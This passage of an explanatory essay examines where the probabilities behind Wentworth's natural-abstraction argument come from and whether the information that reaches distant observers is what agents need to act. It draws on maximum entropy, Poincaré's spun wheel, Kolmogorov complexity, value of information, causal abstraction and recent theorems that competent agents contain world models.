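Part of step 4 needs no probabilities. If the laws conserve energy, a sealed gas has the same energy tomorrow as today whatever microstate it starts in, so this holds under every distribution over microstates. The claim that everything else disappears does depend on the distribution.

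### Wentworth on a deterministic universe

Daniel Filan raised this problem in the AXRP interview. He accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe is deterministic and reversible, and he asked why anything inside such a universe would be uncertain.

Wentworth answered that the loss occurs between the balls on a billiard table and the person looking at them. The laws never turn two different states of the balls into the same state, but many states look the same to someone with a ruler. Filan objected that the observer is a physical system too. In a chaotic system, small differences in one ball's position greatly affect the others, so the balls are in a sense measuring one another extremely well. Filan asked why the observer doesn't measure them equally well.

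Wentworth agreed that a person could happen to start out with a perfect record of the balls, and that such a world would be coherent. But we can observe that people don't have such records. You could ask someone to guess the positions of the balls, measure the actual positions to the nanometre, and calculate how much information the guesses contained. He also pointed out that a person has far fewer atoms than the rest of the universe, so the person's state can't encode the rest unless it has a very simple structure.

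The counting argument works for the universe but not for a box of gas. A person has about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms and a litre of air has about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so a device with as many atoms as a person could in principle use 280,000 of them to record each molecule. We are ignorant of the gas because of how our senses and instruments interact with it, which is a fact about observers like us. This ignorance also leaves open which probability distribution an observer should use.

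### Quantum chance

Quantum mechanics is one possible source of the probabilities. AI Impacts' *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* describes a pinball bouncing between round disks, where an error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres in 12 collisions. Better engineering can't eliminate the initial error, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can set the ball's starting position and speed.

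Wentworth relied on the same process when he argued that collisions in a gas magnify quantum uncertainty. If quantum events are truly random, this is a strong answer to both problems. Even someone who knew everything about the present couldn't predict where the molecules would be a second later, and the later state wouldn't determine the earlier one.

But experiments haven't established that the randomness is fundamental. In the many-worlds interpretation, the quantum state of the whole universe evolves reversibly, so Filan's question applies to that state instead. Quantum theory also gives probabilities only for a specified quantum state, and locality doesn't specify one.

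Quantum chance also falls short as a basis for the locality argument because it explains the noise but not the information in the summary. Wentworth and Lorell's gas example starts with an observer who is unsure of the temperature. For someone who already knows it, distant chunks of the gas share almost no information. If you think every temperature from 0 to 100 °C is equally likely, a thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree gives you about 10 bits. If you already know the temperature to the nearest degree, it gives you about 3.3 bits. The difference comes from what you knew beforehand, not from quantum chance. Either way, you learn about the same quantity, so observers can share a summary even when it contains different amounts of information for them.

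### Ignorance and maximum entropy

In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed treating the probabilities in the theory of gases as a description of what we know. His rule, *maximum entropy*, is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit your information. Suppose you know only that a die's average roll is 4.5, compared with 3.5 for a fair die. The rule gives the faces from one to six probabilities of about 5, 8, 11, 17, 24 and 35 percent. For a gas with a known average energy, it gives the distribution physicists normally use, in which the probability of a microstate falls exponentially with its energy.

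*Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* applies this rule to whatever an observer of a gas can't predict from the conserved quantities. It also explains what happens to the observer's other information. At first the observer knows the leading digits of each molecule's position but not the later ones. As the gas evolves, this becomes knowledge of how the leading and later digits are related. Like the note of whether two coins match, this knowledge is only about the two sets of digits together. The observer still has the information but can't use it to predict anything large.

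This approach requires no randomness in the world, but it makes the probabilities depend on the observer. Someone who knows the microstate has nothing left to assign probabilities to. Ignorance alone also doesn't determine a distribution. Suppose a factory makes cubes up to one metre wide. If all widths are equally likely, half the cubes are less than half a metre wide, but if all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth are. For a gas, physicists treat equal volumes in the space of positions and momenta as equally likely, and they need a reason for that choice.

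In the AXRP interview, Wentworth also asked why the usual distributions maximize entropy given the *average* of some quantity, such as energy, when one could impose many other kinds of constraint. He took the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem as a hint, since it connects exactly these distributions with short summaries, but he said it highlights the question without answering it.

### A special beginning for the universe

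In *Time and Chance*, the philosopher David Albert defends an account that gives everyone the same distribution. It combines the laws of motion with the assumptions that the universe began in a state of very low entropy and that every microstate compatible with that beginning was equally likely, measured by volume in the space of positions and momenta. One can then add whatever evidence one has to get probabilities for everything since.

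The laws provide some support for this choice of measure, because they carry any region of microstates to a region of equal volume. Similarly, if the seven states in the three-digit rule's cycle start out equally likely, they stay equally likely. But the rule doesn't determine how likely 000 is, since a system that starts there never leaves. In the same way, the laws may help us choose how to spread probability over microstates with the same energy, but they can't determine how likely each energy is.

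We need to assume a low-entropy beginning because reversible laws treat past and future alike. Nearly all the microstates of a half-melted ice cube in warm water lead to a puddle within the hour. If you gave all those microstates equal probability and ran the laws backwards, you would also conclude that the cube was probably a puddle an hour ago. The assumption rules this out, and it also gives us a reason to trust memories and other records.

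Filan asked Wentworth whether a low-entropy initial state would make the universe easy to encode, and so undermine the argument that a person can't store it. Wentworth replied that he didn't know of such a state. Most cosmologists think the early universe had low entropy, but only compared with what it could have had. By the usual estimate, the part we can now observe had an entropy of around 10⁸⁸ bits, so no person could have stored its exact state, and Wentworth's counting argument still holds.

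Albert's account adds two assumptions that don't follow from locality. People with different evidence will still assign different probabilities. We can test his measure only through its consequences for things like ice cubes and gases, and many other measures would have almost exactly the same consequences for them.

### The spun wheel

The *method of arbitrary functions* turns this last point into an advantage. Henri Poincaré used it to explain why people with very different beliefs about how a wheel is spun should still agree on the odds of red and black.

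Suppose a wheel has 36 equal sectors, alternately red and black, and always starts from the same position. It makes ten turns for each turn per second of starting speed, so starting at two turns per second gives 20 turns. The starting speeds therefore divide into bands 1/360 of a turn per second wide, with the wheel stopping on red in one band and black in the next.

For any distribution of starting speeds with a single peak, the probabilities of successive bands never fall before the peak and never rise after it. The differences between neighbouring red and black bands therefore mostly cancel, and the total probabilities of red and black differ by at most s, the probability of the most likely band. The chance of red is then within s/2 of one half.

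| Belief about the starting speed (turns per second) | Expected number of turns | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around 2, standard deviation 0.2 | about 20 | 50%, give or take at most 0.28 points |
| Bell curve around 3, standard deviation 0.5 | about 30 | 50%, give or take at most 0.11 points |
| Anything from 1 to 2, equally likely | about 15 | 50%, give or take at most 0.14 points |

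Chaos has the same effect. In the system that deletes the first binary digit of a number at each step, suppose Alice thinks larger starting numbers are more likely, with a probability density that rises in a straight line from zero, and Bob thinks smaller ones are, with a density that falls in a straight line to zero. Alice gives the first digit a 75 percent chance of being 1, and Bob gives it 25 percent. Ten steps later, their probabilities that the new first digit is 1 are 50.02 and 49.98 percent. Gas molecules can lose the effects of their starting positions at least as quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Poincaré's example of a slightly displaced gas molecule to illustrate faster-than-exponential separation of paths.

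This approach comes closer to observer independence than the other three because it doesn't require a single correct starting distribution. It also works whether the starting probabilities describe real chances or someone's beliefs. Philosophers including Michael Strevens and Wayne Myrvold have built modern accounts of probability on this idea.

The method still needs a starting distribution that is smooth over the relevant range. A machine whose launch speeds have a standard deviation of only 0.0005 turns per second can aim for the middle of a red sector and hit red more than 99 percent of the time. Someone might also believe, for no good reason, that the starting speed always falls in one of the red bands, and the laws of motion don't rule this out. We could explain why real speeds are distributed smoothly by studying the muscles of the person who spins the wheel, but that explanation would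 also need a smooth distribution for the state of the muscles.

The agreement also covers only some outcomes. The people listed in the table agree about the colour but expect very different numbers of turns. In a gas, observers with different smooth beliefs will come to agree about how molecules are spread at a given energy, but they can still disagree about the energy. The method therefore supports step 3 for a wide range of observers, even if they have different expectations about the quantities that survive.

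### Why nearly equal probabilities are not enough

The translatability theorem makes a stronger assumption, that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probability to every outcome they both model. If two agents learn from the same long series of events, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, their predictions about the rest of the series will eventually almost match. But the theorem doesn't cover approximate agreement.

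The natural latents of such agents can be far apart, as in the example of the million-bit channel. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also shows that this gap can grow exponentially with the difference between the agents' distributions. If each agent gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, their distributions differ by about 100 bits. For a channel that carries 2⁵⁰ bits, about 10¹⁵, their latents then differ by all 10¹⁵ bits, while the errors in mediation and redundancy remain around 10⁻¹⁵ bits.

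Exact natural latents are even more sensitive. In a discussion of an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, one participant called probabilities of zero "extremely load-bearing". If an agent gives every combination of two parts' states a nonzero probability, no nontrivial constraint between the parts holds exactly for that agent, as in the Ising magnet. Conservation laws give all agents a reason to assign zero probability to the same combinations, but ordinary regularities, such as a bicycle's paint being the same colour all over, do not.

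### Replacing probabilities with program length

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* gives a version of the theory without a shared probability distribution. A Solomonoff inductor is an ideal reasoner that considers every program that could have produced its data and favours short ones. In the post's example, one inductor walks into a foreign bar, points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender, also an inductor, brings the drink the customer expected. The question is how they could agree on what kind of drink it was after so little communication.

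The theory replaces entropy with *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. Each drink is a string of data. A natural latent is now a piece of program, Λ, that is part of both a nearly shortest description of all the drinks together and a nearly shortest description of each drink alone. Suppose each beer takes 12,000 bits to describe, 10,000 for what all the beers have in common and 2,000 for random details of that glass. Describing five beers separately takes 60,000 bits, while describing them together takes 20,000. The common 10,000 bits satisfy both conditions.

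If the customer and the bartender each find such a latent, a short program can turn either latent into the other. They can also agree on how to sort the drinks into kinds, provided that each kind has its own natural latent and different kinds share nothing. Real kinds of drink do share features, such as being liquids in glasses, but according to the post, the customer and the bartender already know these shared features, so their descriptions need to cover only what remains.

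This approach helps with the case of the person who knows everything, because the complete list of the gear's atomic positions and velocities is a single string that has a complexity even for someone who has already read it. A joint description of two patches can be shorter than two separate descriptions, because it has to state the speed of rotation only once.

However, the theorem's error includes a multiple of log K(x), which is too large for a summary as short as the gear's. At ten bits per number, a patch of a trillion atoms takes about 6 × 10¹³ bits to describe, and the logarithm of that is about 46 bits. Such a patch determines the gear's rim speed to about 0.2 millimetres per second, so over a range of one metre per second, the speed carries only about 12 bits. The theorem is more useful for long shared descriptions, like those of the beers.

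It also isn't clear how often these latents exist. A reviewer noted that the post lacks rigorous examples and suggested that feeding long random strings into one fixed, complicated program would probably produce one. Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so we can't check whether a real bar has such a latent.

The two inductors need the same data, the same background knowledge and nearly the same programming language, but they no longer need the same probabilities. If their languages differ, the error grows by the length of a program that translates between them. For any string, however random it looks, someone could design a language in which a one-letter program prints it. So the choice of language now determines much of what the choice of probabilities determined before.

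## What reaches a distant observer and what an agent needs to act

Step 7 of the locality argument is that observers are distant from most of what they model, so the information that still reaches them at that distance is the information they need. But what observers need depends on their goals, and nothing in steps 1 to 6 depends on those goals.

Suppose a room contains a safe with £1,000 inside, and whoever opens it keeps the money. The lock has a million possible six-digit combinations. Information about the safe's temperature reaches everyone in the room, because the steel warms or cools the air around it. This information is also redundant, since any large enough patch of the steel gives the same reading. The combination depends on the positions of a few metal discs behind the door, and information about it doesn't reach anyone in the room.

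A visitor gets one try at the combination. If she guesses, her chance of being right is one in a million, so the try is worth a tenth of a penny on average. If she knew the combination, the try would be worth £1,000, so knowing it is worth £999.999 to her. Knowing the temperature is worth nothing to her, because her chance would still be one in a million.

Decision theorists call this quantity the *value of information*:

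V = E[max over a of E(U(a)|Y)] − max over a of E(U(a)).

Here Y is the information, a is an action and U(a) is its payoff. The first term is the average payoff of someone who reads Y before choosing, and the second is the payoff of the best choice made without Y. V is never negative, because a reader can always ignore Y. V is zero if the same action is best for every value of Y.

The number of bits is a poor guide to this value. If the safe's temperature could be anywhere within a ten-degree range, knowing it to a tenth of a degree provides about 6.6 bits, which are worthless to the visitor. The first five digits of the combination provide 16.6 bits and are worth about £100. The last digit provides 3.3 bits but adds £900 for someone who already has the other five.

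### How goals determine relevance

The safe's temperature can be valuable to someone else. Suppose the owner, who knows the combination, keeps photographic film worth £200 inside. There is a 5 percent chance that the safe will get hotter than 30 °C, which would ruin the film. Moving the film elsewhere costs £20. Without a warning, her best choice is to leave the film there, at an average loss of £10. If a thermometer warned her in time, she would move the film only when necessary, at an average cost of £1. The thermometer is therefore worth £9 to her.

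The owner only needs to know whether the temperature is about to pass 30 °C. Grouping states in this way is called *state abstraction*. The coarsest grouping that still supports the best action merges two states whenever the same action is best in both. This leaves two groups for the owner. The visitor's grouping ignores the temperature and has a million groups, one for each combination. If she brings a drill that opens any safe, all the combinations merge into one group, so the grouping depends on her tools as well as her goals.

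This grouping may be useless for a different goal, or even for predicting what happens next. A stricter state abstraction merges two states only if every action has the same payoff in both and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities. It keeps more detail, but an agent can use it to plan several steps ahead.

Millidge points out that a useful abstraction need not be a blurred version of the real system. A frictionless plane, for example, leaves out a force that every real plane exerts. It works well for questions that hardly depend on friction, but it would be a bad model for designing brakes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise holds that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose, at a level of detail that depends on its use.

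### Predicting and intervening

The Telephone Theorem uses only the probabilities of the layers, so it holds whether or not one layer causes the next. Those probabilities are enough for prediction, but someone who wants to act has to know what would happen if they changed something. For example, a thermometer's reading and the temperature of the room carry nearly the same information. Heating the room raises the reading, but holding a match under the thermometer hardly warms the room. A record of how often the two values occur together doesn't show this difference.

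Research on *causal abstraction* asks when a summary also gives the right answers about interventions. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, set out a definition that they trace to work by Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017. It compares a detailed model L with a simpler model H. One function, τ, turns each state of L into a state of H, and another, ω, turns each intervention on L into an intervention on H. The simpler model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every permitted intervention i,

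P(H after ω(i)) = τ(P(L after i)).

You get the same probabilities whether you intervene on the detailed system and then summarize the result or intervene directly on the summary.

Simon's building, with two rooms of two cubicles each, satisfies this condition if τ gives the two room averages. Warming either cubicle in room A, a₁ or a₂, by two degrees raises the room's average by one degree. Both cubicles have the same link to room B, so the two averages then change in the same way whichever cubicle is warmed. "Raise room A by one degree" therefore has a definite effect on the averages. If only a₂ touched room B, warming a₂ would heat room B slightly sooner than warming a₁ would, and the instruction would be ambiguous.

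According to Saulus and colleagues, Beckers and Halpern observed in 2019 that this definition can be too weak, because an unfortunate choice of probabilities can hide differences between the two models' mechanisms. Their stricter version requires that, for every distribution over the detailed model's background conditions, some distribution for the simpler model makes the two agree. The summary then depends less on one choice of probabilities, but someone still has to choose which interventions count.

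Conservation alone doesn't make a quantity useful for acting. The total electric charge in a sealed, insulated room stays the same whatever the people inside do, so they can't use it to change anything. Knowing it can only help them rule out plans. The gear's rotation is also the same from one shell of metal to the next, but a brake on the rim slows every shell. The rotation is useful for acting because it persists when left alone and changes when someone acts on it. The Telephone Theorem applies to both quantities in the same way, since each matches between layers.

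Jaynes, whom Millidge quotes, gives a better argument that agents can ignore microscopic detail. He reasoned that if people can reproduce an effect, then any details they did not reproduce must be irrelevant to it. Someone who opens a safe every morning never puts the atoms of the dial in the same positions twice, so those positions can't matter. But the person does have to dial the same combination every time. Jaynes's argument supports large-scale descriptions of things people can reliably do, but it doesn't imply that the facts in those descriptions reach distant observers.

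### How agents change what travels

Step 7 also treats the observer's distance as fixed, but people often move closer to the things they care about or build instruments that detect what their senses miss. The visitor could press a stethoscope against the door and listen to the discs, and a locksmith could drill a small hole and look at them. They can then share what they learn with distant observers. If the locksmith writes the combination on a card, someone on the other side of the world can read it in a photograph.

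Copying can protect information against noise, but agents also choose what to copy. In Wentworth's example, if a single tree were all that remained after the Earth's destruction, much of its DNA sequence would not help predict anything far away. When there are many similar trees, you can learn a lot about the others from the sequence of one, so what their DNA has in common can be a natural abstraction.

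Apple growers have produced this change on purpose. All Granny Smith trees descend, by grafting, from one seedling that grew near Sydney in the 1860s. At first its exact genetic sequence could be found in only one garden. Growers liked the fruit and grafted cuttings onto other trees, so today you can read almost the same sequence from trees on several continents. The information became redundant because people wanted it, which reverses the order in step 7.

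This can help the locality argument, because useful information tends to become available to more observers. But it also means that earlier agents selected the information those observers receive.

Agents also deliberately prevent information from travelling, as when they keep a safe's combination, a password or a sealed bid secret. Where people compete, a fact can be valuable because few people know it, so redundancy may be a sign that the fact is no longer worth much.

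### Goals that concern distant things

A defender of step 7 can reply that most goals concern things far away in space or time. A farmer who sows wheat in autumn wants a harvest the following summer. Knowing how much seed she sowed will help her predict that harvest, but knowing the exact motion of each air molecule on the day of sowing won't. Wentworth adds that natural abstractions are relevant to many things in many places, so they are likely to be relevant to whatever a particular agent cares about.

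The reply is right about someone who only makes forecasts, because each layer screens off the source from whatever lies beyond it.

It does not generally hold for someone who can act on the source. Suppose the visitor wants the £1,000 to pay next month's rent. Her goal is a month away, and whether she reaches it depends on whether the safe opens. But if she guesses at random, her chance of opening the safe is one in a million whatever the combination is, so someone who doesn't know what she dialled learns nothing about the combination from hearing that the safe opened. Even someone who knows what she dialled learns only about 0.00002 bits on average from hearing whether it opened.

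By this measure, the combination has almost no connection to next month's rent, although knowing it would have guaranteed the payment. The outcome depends on the combination and the visitor's choice together, just as the note that records only whether two coins match depends on both coins. The Telephone Theorem takes the probabilities as given, including those of the visitor's choice, but learning the combination would change her choice and therefore those probabilities.

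### What competent agents have to know

Another defence is that an agent with many goals can't keep a separate summary for each and needs a general predictive model. Several recent theorems support this.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states. The agent can see the complete state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions whose effects don't change over time. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then someone who observes only its choices can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

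√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. One is to get a certain result from an action at most k times in a series of attempts, and the other is to get it more than k times. A competent agent chooses the easier goal, so the value of k at which it switches shows roughly how often the action works. For an action that works half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error in this estimate is at most 7.5 percentage points for n = 101 and 0.75 points for n = 10,001.

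The paper also reports a test of simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's assumption did not hold. The recovered model's average error still fell as the goals got longer, roughly in line with the theorem's prediction.

A second theorem shows that this result requires longer-term goals. If an agent's goals concern only what happens immediately after its first action, its choices place no useful limits on any of these probabilities, even if it always chooses the best action. Richens and colleagues conclude that such an agent doesn't need a world model. They also stress that their main theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

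The model recovered in the main theorem includes the probabilities for every state in the description of the environment, so it need not be a small summary. If that description listed the position of every atom, the agent's choices would have to reflect how the atoms move. The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent, without explaining how it acquired its knowledge. An agent that could open any safe on request would have to know or find out each combination, and that information doesn't reach a distant observer.

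*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the state. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states and the agent can achieve one without noticing. The agent needs the right probabilities to choose the easier goal, but can then act at random. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to the agent's observations, it would not need to know the underlying world.

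*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses bets to study agents with limited views. The agent bets on whether a series of actions will lead to a given observation. If two histories call for confident bets in opposite directions, an agent that remembers them as the same must make the wrong bet after at least one of them. Suppose an event has a 75 percent chance after one history and a 25 percent chance after the other. If an agent confuses such histories in a tenth of the cases tested, its success rate falls short of the best possible by at least 3.3 percent on average.

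Such bets don't reveal exact probabilities, because an agent that always bets on the more likely side behaves the same at 60 percent as at 90. Finding the exact probability requires offering the agent choices between a bet on the event and lotteries with different known chances.

Nayebi also proves that two agents must have the same memories, apart from the labels, if their errors on the same family of tests become negligible and each remembers only the distinctions that confident bets in those tests require. This is closer to step 8 than the other results, but it assumes that the agents remember nothing else and that they face the same tests, which matters because "Necessity is task-relative".

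An agent may also have to cope with changes in its environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision. The decision affects the agent's payoff but not the environment, and the best choice depends on the environment. The paper assumes that the agent performs well after a wide range of changes to any of the environment's variables, and that it knows what has changed. In almost all such problems, the agent's choices then determine an approximate causal model of the environment, which becomes exact as those choices approach the best possible.

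This model covers only the variables that influence the payoff. Suppose the owner always uses her birthday as the combination. A visitor who could adapt to any such change would have to know that the birthday determines the combination and not the other way round. The model doesn't need to include the temperature, because it doesn't influence the payoff.

An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and colleagues point out that it can plan perfectly from a table of what follows each action, without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. For example, the table might include the wall thermometer's reading and the room's temperature without showing which one causes the other at any given moment.

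These theorems strengthen the case that competent agents need models containing the distinctions their tasks depend on. They don't close the gap in step 7, because those tasks can depend on information that never leaves its source.

### A repaired step 7

A version of step 7 that allows for the safe would need a condition on what the agent can do. Take a system with a layer around it and an agent outside. Suppose that the agent's goals concern only things outside the layer, and that its actions don't affect the inside or what crosses the layer. Then for every action a,

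E(U(a)|M,X) = E(U(a)|M),

where X is the state of the inside and M is a complete record of the layer. Someone who knows M can't improve their choice by learning X, so the extra information has a value of zero. If the layer is far enough out, M contains only the information about X that survived the trip.

The visitor doesn't meet this condition, because turning the dial moves the discs inside the door. Neither does someone who copies the combination and sends it elsewhere, because that changes what crosses the layer.

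The condition shows that the surviving information is enough, but not that the agent needs all of it. The agent needs all of it only if its goals are varied enough that every distinction in the surviving information sometimes changes the best action. If those distinctions call for confident bets in opposite directions, Nayebi's theorem implies that a competent agent must remember them.

The designer who wants to know how fast the turning gear will drive the next one comes close to meeting the condition on actions, because she works outside the gear and needs to know little about it except its rotation. A mechanic checking the same gear for a hairline crack does not meet the condition, because the crack may not measurably affect the rotation. He has to stop the gear and examine its teeth up close.
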